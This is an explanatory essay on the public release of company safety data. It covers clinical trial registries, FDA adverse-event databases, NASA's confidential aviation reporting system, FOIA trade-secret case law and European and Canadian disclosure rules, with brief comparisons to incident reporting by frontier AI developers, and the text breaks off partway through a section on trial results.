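# Public release of company safety data: clinical trial registries, FDA adverse-event databases, aviation's confidential reporting system, and frontier AI

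## What companies report to regulators and how the public gets to see it

Governments require companies in many industries to report safety information about their products, and agencies release some of it to the public in various forms. In medicine, US law requires the results of many drug and device trials to be posted on a public website under the sponsor's name. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, publishes reports of harm to patients after removing the patients' names. In aviation, NASA collects pilots' reports of their own mistakes and of hazards, and publishes a selection without identifying details.

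All these arrangements deal with the same imbalance. A company tests its product, receives the complaints and keeps the raw records. Its regulator learns what the company must submit and what users report directly, and the public learns less still. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) measured one such gap from inside the FDA, using 103 letters sent between 2008 and 2017 in which the agency refused to start reviewing a drug application because it was incomplete. The letters contained 644 reasons, about three in ten of which concerned the drug's safety or efficacy. The FDA generally may not disclose such a letter while the drug is unapproved, so the public has to rely on the company to disclose it. Companies disclosed 16 of the 103 letters and 35 of the 644 reasons, and none released a letter in full. The FDA later posted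 redacted copies of 29 letters after approving the drugs, with a median delay of 34 months. In July 2019, 66 of the letters were still secret.

Companies have reasons to withhold safety information, and regulators take them seriously. One is that disclosure could help competitors. A trial's protocol, its detailed written plan, may contain a trade secret (commercially valuable information that its owner takes steps to keep secret) or confidential commercial information (business information that a government body may withhold even if it is not a trade secret). Each term has its own legal tests. Companies also worry that an injured customer's lawyer could use a safety report as an admission that the product caused the injury. The US rule for drug makers, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the Code of Federal Regulations, addresses this worry by allowing a company that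 files a report to deny that its drug caused the harm.

Safety reporting also depends on candour. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American pilots and airlines, opened a programme for reporting safety problems. It received no reports in its first six months, according to AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*, a pilots' association's interview with Linda Connell, who directed the later NASA system. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that another body would have to receive the reports. NASA took over in 1976 and from the start received about 400 reports a month. The FAA strengthened its promise of immunity from penalties at about the same time, so either change might explain most of the increase.

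Secrecy can also cause harm, and the standard example comes from aviation. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance to approach Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instruction at the same place and just cleared the mountain. That was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines. Connell told AOPA that United had also informed the FAA, which did not know what to do with the information.

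Secrecy also biases the evidence that outsiders see. If researchers publish only the trials that went well, doctors will think a treatment is better than it is. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) gives this bias as a reason for reporting every result. Secrecy does not reliably keep a company out of court either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how tobacco companies paid for public statements stressing doubt while their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. Litigation eventually forced disclosure of the evidence, and a 1998 settlement committed the companies to payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

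Bommasani and colleagues tell that story to make a point about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They do not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to these developers, but they note that the developers have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. There are few such developers, and the public cannot see most of the incident reports they now file with governments, so legislators face the same choice they once faced over drugs and aircraft.

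### Three systems for releasing safety information

A trial registry is a public database in which researchers record a clinical trial and its planned outcome measures at or near the trial's start. The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the trial's sponsor, often the company developing the product, to use it unless the sponsor passes that duty to the lead investigator. The sponsor must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and state what the trial will measure and when. The sponsor must normally submit results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, whatever those data show. This duty is called a results mandate. The submission covers how many people started and finished, how each group fared on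 each planned measure, and how many people died or suffered serious harm. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, posts the results within 30 days. Phase 1 drug trials, which are early tests mainly of safety and dose, are exempt.

The FDA's databases collect reports of adverse events, which are harms that follow the use of a product already on sale, whether or not the product caused them. A drug company has 15 calendar days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected (not listed on the drug's label). It reports other events every quarter for three years after approval and once a year after that. Doctors and patients can also report events, but FDA's *Reporting By Health Professionals* states that they don't have to. In March 2026 the agency began to merge seven databases, which together received about 6 million reports a year, into one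 public system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). AEMS publishes reports in real time, whereas the public used to wait for quarterly releases. The FDA expects this to reduce requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, tells the firm's clients that the launch does not change what companies must submit.

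NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with money from the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and others voluntarily report mistakes, hazards and near misses. In exchange, the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for many unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. But NASA forwards any report of an accident or a crime to the authorities with the reporter's name on it. Analysts screen every other report, remove whatever would identify the people involved and destroy the original, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Connell put the share of reports that reach the public online database at about 7 percent in 2018. NASA also sends alerts to whoever can fix a hazard (36 alerts in February 2026) and prints excerpts from reports in a monthly newsletter.

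### Test results and event reports

ClinicalTrials.gov holds the results of planned tests, while AEMS and ASRS hold reports of unplanned events. A trial's sponsor declares in advance how many people it means to enrol and what it will measure, so an outsider can notice when a promised result is missing. An event report exists only if someone noticed that something went wrong and wrote it down. If no reports arrive, the product may be safe, few people may be using it, or users may not know where to complain.

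Event reports can still reveal problems that tests miss. A trial enrols a limited number of people under controlled conditions, and FDA's *The Public's Stake in Adverse Event Reporting* points out that serious problems can emerge once millions use a product. The categories overlap in one case, when a participant falls ill during a trial. That illness belongs in the trial's published tables as part of a planned count.

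Who reports matters just as much. The FDA receives reports from individuals and companies, and a drug company must review what it learns from any source, including foreign sales and unpublished papers. If the company fails to keep records and report, the FDA may withdraw approval of the drug. ASRS receives reports mostly from individuals. Of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695, private and other general aviation pilots 1,418, and flight attendants 1,302. Most of the rest came from controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and military personnel, and NASA's tally has no category for airlines.

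The success of ASRS, aviation's confidential reporting system, is weaker evidence than it may look that companies would be more candid in confidence. A pilot who admits a mistake fears losing a licence, and a promise of immunity removes much of that fear. Companies worry about rivals, lawsuits and sales, and hiding a pilot's name does little about these. A legislature can also compel companies to report, as it does with drug makers.

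### De-identification, aggregation and denominators

De-identification means removing details that would reveal the person or company behind a report. ASRS records often replace a real airport's name with "Airport ZZZ", so that the location doesn't identify a pilot who reports taking a wrong turn there. Removing details can make the records less useful. According to the FAA, published records left out the aircraft's make and model until 1995, which would have made it harder to find a fault specific to one type. De-identification also depends on having many possible authors. Thousands of airline pilots write to NASA every month, so an unnamed report could have come from any of them. If there were only five possible authors, the events described might be enough to identify the one who wrote it.

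Aggregation means publishing totals instead of individual reports. Chahal and colleagues did this with the FDA's refusal letters. They reported that 102 of the 644 reasons for refusal concerned clinical safety, but readers cannot tell which drugs or companies those reasons applied to.

A rate is a count of events divided by a denominator, the amount of use or exposure. Suppose that the FDA holds 50 reports of fainting for a drug taken by 10,000 people and 200 for a drug taken by a million. The first drug has 5 reports per 1,000 users and the second has 0.2, so the first has 25 times the reporting rate despite having fewer reports. Trial results include the denominator, because the sponsor must state how many people in each group were at risk. AEMS has no denominator, and the FDA warns that nobody can work out from its reports how often an event occurs. Sales figures would only partly fix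 this, since some people report the same event twice and others never report.

### Five questions to ask of any system

Disclosure systems differ in so many details that it helps to put the same questions to each of them.

1. Who must report, and what triggers the duty? The trigger can be a milestone, such as the enrolment of a trial's first participant, or a piece of news, such as a death that reaches a drug company's safety office. The wording decides how much room a company has to stay quiet. For events in ordinary use, a drug maker must report whether or not it believes that its drug was to blame.

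2. What may the company or the agency withhold? A trial sponsor may black out trade secrets and confidential commercial information in its protocol before submitting it, but it may not use that permission to hold back results that the rule specifically requires. In AEMS the main protection is for people: the FDA may not release the names of patients, health professionals or hospitals.

3. When does release happen? Deadlines on paper can stretch. The sponsor of a trial of an unapproved drug can postpone its results by certifying that it may yet seek approval, generally for up to two years from the certification. For a device that the FDA has not yet approved or cleared, even the registration stays hidden until the agency does so, unless the sponsor agrees to earlier posting.

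4. Who holds the data? The FDA collects adverse-event reports and also has the power to act against the companies that send them. Aviation splits these roles: NASA holds the reports, and the FAA may not ask it who wrote them. Because NASA destroys the originals, nobody can go back to them later, whether to punish a pilot or to check a fact.

5. What can outsiders infer? A trial's tables can show how often a harm occurred in the people who took a drug and in those who did not. A cluster of AEMS reports may amount to a safety signal, a pattern that suggests a possible hazard and calls for further study. The agency posts a list of these every quarter, and FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* cautions that a drug's appearance there is not a finding against it. An ASRS narrative can explain how a competent crew came to descend too early, but the FAA advises against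 using the collection to judge whether such errors are becoming more common.

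## How the law separates trade secrets from safety information

A US federal agency that receives a FOIA request for a company's safety records must release them unless one of the statute's exemptions applies. Exemption 4 is the one that usually blocks the release of company records. It covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information" that the agency obtained from a person and that is "privileged or confidential". Most disputes over safety data are about the meaning of "confidential", which Congress did not define. Courts have changed their reading of the word three times since 1974.

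Under FOIA, the term "trade secret" keeps less safety data closed than its usual definition would. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, limited the term to a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a business uses to make its goods and that resulted from innovation or substantial effort. According to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, courts have applied this definition to drug formulas and aircraft blueprints but not to the features and performance of car airbags. Those details describe the finished product and reveal nothing about how the company makes it. By the same reasoning, a test result showing that a product hurts people would rarely be a trade secret.

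The term "commercial" is much broader, and even a non-profit can supply commercial information. "Obtained from a person" means the information came from outside the government, though an agency may also black out anything in its own documents that would reveal what a company told it. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part.

### Critical Mass and the nuclear industry's own reports

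In FOIA's early years, courts decided whether business information was confidential by asking whether the government had promised secrecy or whether the company usually kept such information to itself. The D.C. Circuit replaced that approach in 1974. In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*, it held that business information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. A company's wish for privacy was no longer enough without evidence of one of these harms.

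A 1984 request from Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, strained this test. The group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, for a series of reports on how utilities were building and running their plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities had set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, had produced the reports and voluntarily given them to the NRC. The reports drew on candid comments from plant employees, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a summary in an environmental law journal.

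The NRC refused to release the reports, and the parties spent eight years arguing over whether disclosure would do harm. The NRC had the power to demand this kind of information, so it could not easily claim that it would stop receiving it if the reports were published. The dispute shifted to whether public reports would be less frank. A district judge twice accepted that their quality would suffer, but each time a different D.C. Circuit panel found the evidence too weak and ordered the judge to reconsider.

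On August 21, 1992, the full court voted seven to four to settle the dispute by changing the test. It kept the 1974 test for information that companies have to submit. For information they volunteer, it created a simpler rule under which Exemption 4 applies if the company would not customarily release such information to the public, and nobody has to prove harm. The INPO reports easily met that standard and stayed confidential.

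The Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) sets out the majority's reasons. When a company volunteers information, the government mainly wants to keep receiving it, since a company that dislikes publicity can stop sending it. When the law compels a report, the government will still receive one but worries about its reliability, because a company that fears publication might make the report vaguer. The company's interest differs too. A company compelled to report is entitled to protection against commercial injury, while one that volunteers information is, in the majority's view, entitled to protection for anything it would ordinarily keep private, for whatever reason.

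That reasoning works best where the government cannot obtain the information any other way. It fits this case less well because the NRC could have ordered the utilities to supply much of the same material. The majority's rule also gives a report on reactor safety the same protection as a list of customers. The four dissenting judges objected that the new rule departed from precedent, conflicted with FOIA's purpose of disclosure and ignored the character of the information.

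The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 1993, and every agency then had to apply the distinction between voluntary and compulsory reports. The Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Lets Critical Mass Stand* (1993) explained that a submission was compulsory if the agency had exercised its authority to require it. Even a company that chose to bid for a government contract could not call its paperwork voluntary if the agency required it from every bidder. Public access therefore depended partly on whether an agency used its power to demand a report. If the agency had that power but only requested the report, it could probably keep the report secret.

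The effect on the public was small but measurable. The GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's audit office, examined cases in which both bodies noticed the same hazard. The NRC issued about 90 public notices a year warning plants of potential problems. In about 12 cases over two years, it drafted or considered a notice and then dropped it because INPO had already warned the industry in a report that the public could not see. One case concerned a type of pressure relief valve whose nozzles staff had set wrongly at three plants over several years, an error that could disable a safety system. INPO's warning about the valves went to every utility but not to people living near the plants.

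GAO found no sign that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections, and noted that much of the factual information about individual events was public anyway. Plants had to report shutdowns and other specified events directly to the NRC, which released those reports. Outsiders mainly lost access to INPO's analysis and to the knowledge that the NRC considered a fault at one plant relevant to others. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had already issued a warning. Because the compulsory record of events was public, keeping the voluntary discussion of their causes private did limited damage.

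### What Argus Leader changed

The next change came in a case about food stamp payments to stores. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country received in food stamps every year. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts. After a two-day trial, a district judge found the predicted competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. A grocers' trade association took the case to the Supreme Court and won in June 2019.

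The Court held that "confidential" in Exemption 4 has its ordinary meaning, "private" or "secret". It rejected the 1974 test because it found no basis in the statute for requiring substantial competitive harm. It also criticised the 1992 compromise, seeing no good reason to give one word two very different meanings depending on how a record reached the government. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* describes two conditions that the Court considered. The first, that the company customarily keeps the information private, is always required. The second is that the government gives some assurance that it will keep the information private. The Court did not decide whether the second is required, because the Department of Agriculture had plainly given such an assurance.

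In practice, the lenient treatment given since 1992 to companies that submit information voluntarily now extends to those legally required to report. This is a large change for safety data, most of which is submitted under a legal requirement. Before 2019, a manufacturer had to persuade an agency, and perhaps a judge, that publishing a compulsory report would help its rivals or hurt the government's work. Since then, it has been able to establish that a report is "confidential" largely by showing that it, or its industry, keeps such reports private.

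The old distinction between voluntary and required submissions partly survives outside the definition. Congress has written separate protections for certain voluntary programmes, including some that collect aviation data. Agencies also have more power to set terms when reporting is required. According to the Department of Justice, a submission loses its confidential character on receipt if the agency has expressly told the company that it intends to publish the information. A company that reads such a notice can withhold a voluntary report, but not one it is legally required to submit.

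The notice has to be specific, as a passengers' group learned after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the model, then let it fly again in November 2020 after Boeing changed its software and manuals. The group asked for the documents the FAA had relied on, and the agency found more than 100 but withheld or redacted most of them. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023), the group argued before the D.C. Circuit that Boeing could not have expected secrecy, because the head of the FAA had promised Congress transparency and Boeing's chief executive had promised the "most open book the world has ever seen" on the subject.

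The judges held that general promises of openness did not amount to an explicit statement that the FAA would release these documents, especially since an FAA policy forbade staff to release a manufacturer's design data without written permission. They also allowed the FAA to withhold its own comments on Boeing's submissions, since the comments would have revealed Boeing's methods for showing that the aircraft met the rules. According to a Boeing paralegal, even tables of contents were sensitive because they gave rivals an outline of those methods. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (Varadarajan, 2024) cites the Boeing documents as an example of records that could educate the public about safety risks and about whether an agency is doing its job. Under the current reading of Exemption 4, that value does not count in favour of release.

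### The foreseeable harm test and Seife v. FDA

Congress had separately added a requirement of harm to FOIA in 2016. Under that amendment, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The amendment applies to requests made after June 30, 2016. Pollack and Singh (2023) point out in *Foreseeable Harm*, a set of training slides for FOIA officers, that the *Argus Leader* request was older. The Supreme Court therefore had no occasion to consider the new test.

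The Second Circuit's *Seife v. FDA* (2022) was the first appeals court ruling on how the test works with Exemption 4. It concerned Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that affects boys and young men. The company, Sarepta, had sought approval based on two studies of the same twelve patients. FDA reviewers in five offices unanimously recommended against approval because of deficiencies in the studies. The head of the agency's drug centre overruled them, and the FDA approved the drug in September 2016. Charles Seife, a science journalist, requested the records and received about 45,000 pages, with parts of the study reports and their appendices blacked out.

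The court held that Exemption 4 protects the supplier's commercial or financial interests, so an agency must explain how release would damage those interests. It rejected the government's argument that the exemption protects confidentiality itself. Under that reading, every release of a confidential record would cause the relevant harm, and the 2016 amendment would add nothing.

Seife still lost. A Sarepta executive described how rivals could use the withheld details to shorten their own research, design comparative trials or guess the company's next moves. One of Seife's own experts, a former FDA official, said that study results would have a "small incremental value to competitors", and the court treated this as a concession that disclosure would cause some harm. The court refused to require proof that the information would measurably lose value. It also declined to weigh the harm against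 the benefit to patients and doctors, because FOIA has no exception for disclosures that would serve public health.

So the test requires the agency to give reasons, but a company in a competitive industry can usually supply them. The test can make a difference when a record is merely embarrassing. If a company fears only that customers will learn of a defect, the agency has to decide whether the lost sales would be a commercial harm within the exemption. *Seife* does not settle that question, because Sarepta's evidence was about rivals.

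### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

FOIA's exemptions generally permit an agency to withhold records, but they do not limit what Congress may order an agency to publish. That limit comes from the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984).

To sell a pesticide, Monsanto had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit studies of its effects on health and the environment. The company had spent more than $23.6 million on such studies. In 1978 Congress authorised the EPA to disclose health and safety data to the public, even where that would reveal trade secrets, and to rely on one company's data when considering another's application. Monsanto sued, arguing that both provisions took its property, and a district judge blocked them.

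The Supreme Court began with the premise that a trade secret can be property. State law creates the right, and Missouri law recognised it. A trade secret has many features of ordinary property. Its owner can, for example, sell it or place it in a trust. Its value lies in the power to exclude other people, so publication destroys that value. The owner also loses the right by telling the secret to people who have no duty to keep it.

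Government action that reduces the value of property is not always a taking. One factor is whether the action upsets a reasonable expectation, rather than a mere hope, that the owner relied on when investing. The Court therefore considered what Monsanto could reasonably expect under the law in force on the day it submitted each study, and divided the studies into three periods.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then provided | Would disclosure be a taking? |
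|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing on disclosure of safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | An explicit guarantee of secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Possibly, if the other conditions were met |
| From October 1, 1978 | Notice that the EPA could disclose much of the data | No |

Perhaps surprisingly, the Court found that the law's silence about disclosure in the earliest period did not amount to a promise of confidentiality. Monsanto pointed to a criminal statute that punishes officials who leak trade secrets, but the Court replied that the statute covers only disclosure that no law authorises and does not guarantee companies confidentiality. Monsanto should have known that the government might one day decide to publish, because its industry had long been under public scrutiny.

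During the middle period, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the statute barred the EPA from disclosing them if it agreed with the label. If the EPA broke that guarantee under the later law, it could owe Monsanto money. Monsanto had notice that the EPA could disclose the newest data. The Court held that voluntarily submitting studies in exchange for a licence "can hardly be called a taking", as long as the conditions of disclosure are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

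Monsanto objected that submitting its data was hardly a free choice, since a company that refused to hand over its property could not do business. The Court answered that Congress may regulate the sale of pesticides and that Monsanto had kept expanding its research and submitting data after 1978. It added that the company could choose to sell a product only abroad if it valued the secrecy of the data more than access to the American market.

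Even if publishing the data was a taking, that would not have made publication unlawful. The proper remedy was a claim for compensation, and a court could not stop the EPA from publishing. The Supreme Court found that disclosure benefits the public because it can act as a check on the EPA's decisions and lets people judge risks peculiar to their own use of a product. The district judge had thought that the public gained nothing from the data, because the EPA had already checked the product and approved its label.

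A legislature is therefore safest if it sets the disclosure rules before companies submit anything. If it promises secrecy to win their cooperation, withdrawing that promise later can be expensive, at least for data that companies submitted while the promise was in force. Legislators who exempt reports from public-records laws, as some have done for frontier AI developers, can repeal the exemption much more easily for future reports than for old ones.

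Advance notice may not always be enough. The Court relied on an exchange in which Monsanto received a licence to sell a dangerous product. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists. The companies had clear notice, but the majority did not consider permission to keep selling a lawful product a benefit like Monsanto's. The lists were also close to recipes, so the case is a weaker precedent against publishing test results. Still, a law that requires reports from companies that need no licence is more open to this objection than the pesticide law was.

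### Statutes that open safety data and protect formulas

The pesticide law is also a model for separating trade secrets from safety information. Between 1972 and 1978, it protected "trade secrets" without defining them. The EPA argued that the phrase covered little more than formulas and manufacturing processes. Companies sued, and courts adopted a broader definition that could include health and safety studies. The rulings prevented the EPA from publishing much of the evidence behind its decisions.

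In 1978 Congress specified which kinds of information could be disclosed instead of relying on the label "trade secret". Health, safety and environmental data became available on request. Manufacturing and quality control processes stayed confidential, as did certain details of the inert ingredients that companies use to dilute or stabilise the active chemical. The EPA may release this confidential information if it first determines that disclosure is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

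Congress also addressed the complaint that rivals would profit from studies they had not paid for. For a new active ingredient, nobody else could rely on the original company's data to register a product for ten years. Anyone who relied on other data within 15 years of their submission had to compensate the company that submitted them. A competitor could therefore read a study but not freely use it to register its own product. The EPA also may not give the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the original company agrees, which addresses the risk that a rival would use them in a country with weaker protection.

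In its *Reply Brief for the Appellant* in the *Monsanto* case, the Department of Justice also argued that the company's studies were a step towards selling a pesticide, not a product in their own right, and that Monsanto could still sell the pesticide. It added that any market for the studies existed largely because the law required companies to have them. This argument is persuasive for data that a company would never have collected without a regulator, but weaker for research that also helps the company develop its next product, as the district judge found that Monsanto's did.

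Other American laws make a similar distinction. The Toxic Substances Control Act, the general law on industrial chemicals, denies confidential treatment to health and safety studies of chemicals on the market, except for parts that would reveal a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture. FDA regulations for food and colour additives, which the Department of Justice cited in its brief, made available to the public all safety and functionality data that companies submitted.

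Drug law makes the underlying data available later. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act directs the FDA to release a company's unpublished safety and effectiveness data on request, barring extraordinary circumstances, after certain events that reduce the data's commercial value. These events include the company abandoning its application and the FDA becoming able to approve a generic copy of the drug. Until then, outsiders depend mostly on the FDA's reviews and on summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov.

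### Redaction in Europe and Canada

A statute can distinguish trade secrets from safety information in one sentence, but someone then has to apply that distinction to the documents. Sarepta's two study reports were about 100 pages each, with thousands of pages of attachments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, began publishing such reports in October 2016 under its Policy 0070. It publishes them after the decision on a medicine, without waiting for a request.

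Policy 0070 defines commercially confidential information as information that is not already public and whose disclosure may undermine the company's "legitimate economic interest". The company proposes redactions and must justify each one, and the EMA decides whether to accept them. If the company disagrees with the decision, it can ask the EU's General Court to halt publication. Details that might identify patients go through a separate de-identification process, for which the company does the initial work.

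Who decides what to redact seems to matter a great deal. The EMA's report on the policy's first year covers 50 medicines and about 1.3 million published pages. The agency accepted 24 percent of the commercial redactions that companies proposed, and such redactions appeared on about 0.01 percent of the pages. Companies evidently asked for more than they could justify under the policy's definition. These figures exclude material removed to protect patients, which can also limit what a researcher can do with a report.

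The work was expensive for the EMA. It was also easy to postpone, because a publication duty that rests on an agency's own policy depends on that agency's budget and priorities. The EMA suspended new publication in December 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It made an exception for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, and it restarted the policy in September 2023, beginning with medicines that contained new active substances. For nearly five years, most new medicines reached European patients without the reports that the EMA had promised to publish.

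People can also request documents under the EU's general law on access to documents, and two companies challenged how much a regulator may release under it. PTC Therapeutics objected to the release of a clinical study report on Translarna, which, like Exondys 51, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy. MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology studies of Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs. Both argued that such reports should be presumed confidential as a whole, because a rival could use them as a guide to its own application. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, an adviser to the EU's highest court, supported such a presumption in 2019.

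The Court of Justice rejected the companies' appeals on January 22, 2020. It held that the EMA did not have to presume that a whole report was confidential. A company that wants a passage withheld must explain specifically how releasing it would harm the company's commercial interests, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. PTC and MSD had mostly made general claims about the value of their reports.

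The EU wording is close to the American foreseeable harm test, yet Seife lost his bid to obtain trial data, while PTC and MSD failed to block disclosure of theirs. The outcomes differed partly because Sarepta had described specific ways rivals could use particular kinds of detail. EU law also allows an overriding public interest to outweigh commercial harm, whereas the Second Circuit found no such exception in FOIA for public health.

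Canada changed the legal status of the information itself. Health Canada, the country's drug regulator, had offered unpublished trial data to Peter Doshi, an American researcher, only if he signed a confidentiality agreement. He refused, and in 2018 the Federal Court ruled in his favour. Under regulations that took effect in March 2019, clinical information in a drug application stops being confidential business information once Health Canada has made its final decision. The exceptions are information that the company did not use to support the proposed use of the drug, and descriptions of tests or methods that only that company uses. Companies may propose redactions on those grounds, and Health Canada decides whether to accept them. This is close to the arrangement favoured in *Monsanto*, because a company that applies knows in advance what will become public and roughly when.

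Drug companies have objected that a competitor could submit a published report to a regulator in another country. The EMA watermarks each page and makes users accept terms that forbid using the reports to support an application to market a medicine. Many countries also give the original company a period of exclusive rights over its data. Neither protection works everywhere, so the objection has some force, but it concerns the reuse of data. Regulators can prevent that reuse by refusing applications built on somebody else's report, while still letting doctors read it.

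### The FDA's rejection letters

The FDA has recently moved in the same direction with a much shorter document, the complete response letter. The agency sends this letter, which lists an application's deficiencies, when it has finished its review and decided not to approve the drug in its present form. (The refusal letters that Chahal and colleagues studied come earlier, before any full review.) For decades the FDA generally left it to companies to disclose what these letters contained.

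In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters, mostly for products it later approved. In September it released 89 more, including letters about products it had not approved, and announced that it would publish future letters promptly after sending them. It redacts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details. To justify the change, it cited a 2015 analysis by its own staff that compared rejection letters with companies' announcements. The companies had left out 85 percent of the FDA's concerns about safety and efficacy. When the FDA had asked for a new trial, about 40 percent of the announcements did not mention the request.

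Companies have the strongest case against publication when a drug is still in development. Rivals can learn from a letter which trial design failed and what the FDA will demand next, which might save them years. Redaction can remove a formula or a manufacturing fault, but it cannot remove these details without also removing the safety concern. The argument for publication is that the same details protect patients, who might otherwise join another company's trial of an approach the FDA already knows to be flawed.

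Under *Monsanto*, it matters when a company applied. Companies that applied before September 2025 can argue that they relied on FDA regulations restricting what the agency could reveal about unapproved drugs. Companies that apply now have some notice from the FDA's announcement, but an announcement is weaker notice than a regulation or a statute, and a later commissioner could withdraw it as easily as this one made it.

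## Registering clinical trials and posting their results

The FDA publishes rejection letters under its own policy. The release of trial results has a firmer legal basis, because Congress requires sponsors to submit them and NIH to post them. These requirements developed in stages, starting with a 1997 law that barely addressed results.

### How registration became compulsory

The FDA Modernization Act of 1997 required NIH to create a public list of trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. Congress wanted to help patients find experimental treatments, so sponsors had to describe a trial's purpose, who could join, and where it was taking place. They did not have to post the results, and many never listed their trials.

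In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold in America as Paxil. He alleged that the company had run at least five studies of the drug in children and adolescents, published only one, and hidden evidence that it did not work in these patients and might increase suicidal thinking. A 1998 company memo had called it commercially unacceptable to state that the drug had not been shown to work in children. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing but settled in August for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. The settlement did not bind other companies. Spitzer had relied on New York's fraud laws because no federal statute required companies to publish trial results.

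In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would not publish unregistered trials. Sponsors of trials starting from July 2005 had to register them before enrolling anyone. Companies want to appear in these journals because doctors read them, and the threat worked quickly. Between May and October 2005, by the registry staff's count, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714. At first, four companies described the treatments in some entries so vaguely that readers could not tell which drug the trial was testing, but such entries became much rarer over the same months.

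The editors' rule could not bind a company that chose not to publish, and it covered only registration. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 addressed both problems. It expanded the legal duty to register certain trials of drugs, biological products and devices and to report their summary results, according to *Trial Reporting in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2016). The Act initially required results only for products that the FDA had approved, which left out many that failed in development. The 2016 rule extended the requirement to unapproved products, for trials with a completion date of January 18, 2017 or later.

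The government read the law as also excusing some older trials that had ended before the FDA approved the product. Charles Seife, the journalist who sued for the Exondys 51 records, and Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, challenged that reading. A federal judge in New York ruled in their favour in February 2020.

### One trial from registration to results

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the requirement to post results covers a drug trial if it assigns people to a treatment, is past phase 1, studies a product the FDA regulates and has a link to the United States. A company's trial comparing a new migraine drug with a placebo in 600 people would meet the last condition if some of them were at American hospitals. A trial also meets it if the drug is made in America and exported for the trial, or if the trial is run under the FDA's procedure for testing experimental drugs. Most studies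 on ClinicalTrials.gov fall outside this definition because they are observational, test a behavioural therapy or are early-phase trials.

The company enrols its first participant on March 1, 2022, so it must register by March 22. NIH posts the record within 30 days of receiving it. The record gives the trial's design, its planned size, who may take part, where it is running and when the company expects it to end. It also lists the primary outcome measures, which matter most to the trial's question, and the secondary ones. For each measure, the company must state what it will measure, how and when. It would have to write something like "change in the number of migraine days per month, measured in the third month of treatment", because "improvement in migraine" alone would not be specific enough.

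Suppose the company later switches its primary measure to pain after four weeks. It can edit the record, but NIH keeps every earlier version public, so readers can see what changed and when. The registry does not prevent the switch, and some switches have good reasons, such as a measure that proves unreliable. Readers also cannot tell from the date of an edit whether anyone at the company had already looked at the data. The public record can lag behind the real plan because the company generally has to update it only once a year. The deadline is 30 days if the company amends the protocol in a way that it must explain to participants, or if it stops the trial early, which it must report with a brief reason.

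Results are due within one year of the primary completion date, when researchers examine the last participant for the primary outcome. The same rule applies to a trial that ends early. Secondary outcomes that take longer to measure have their own one-year deadline.

The required tables make several familiar ways of flattering a product harder:

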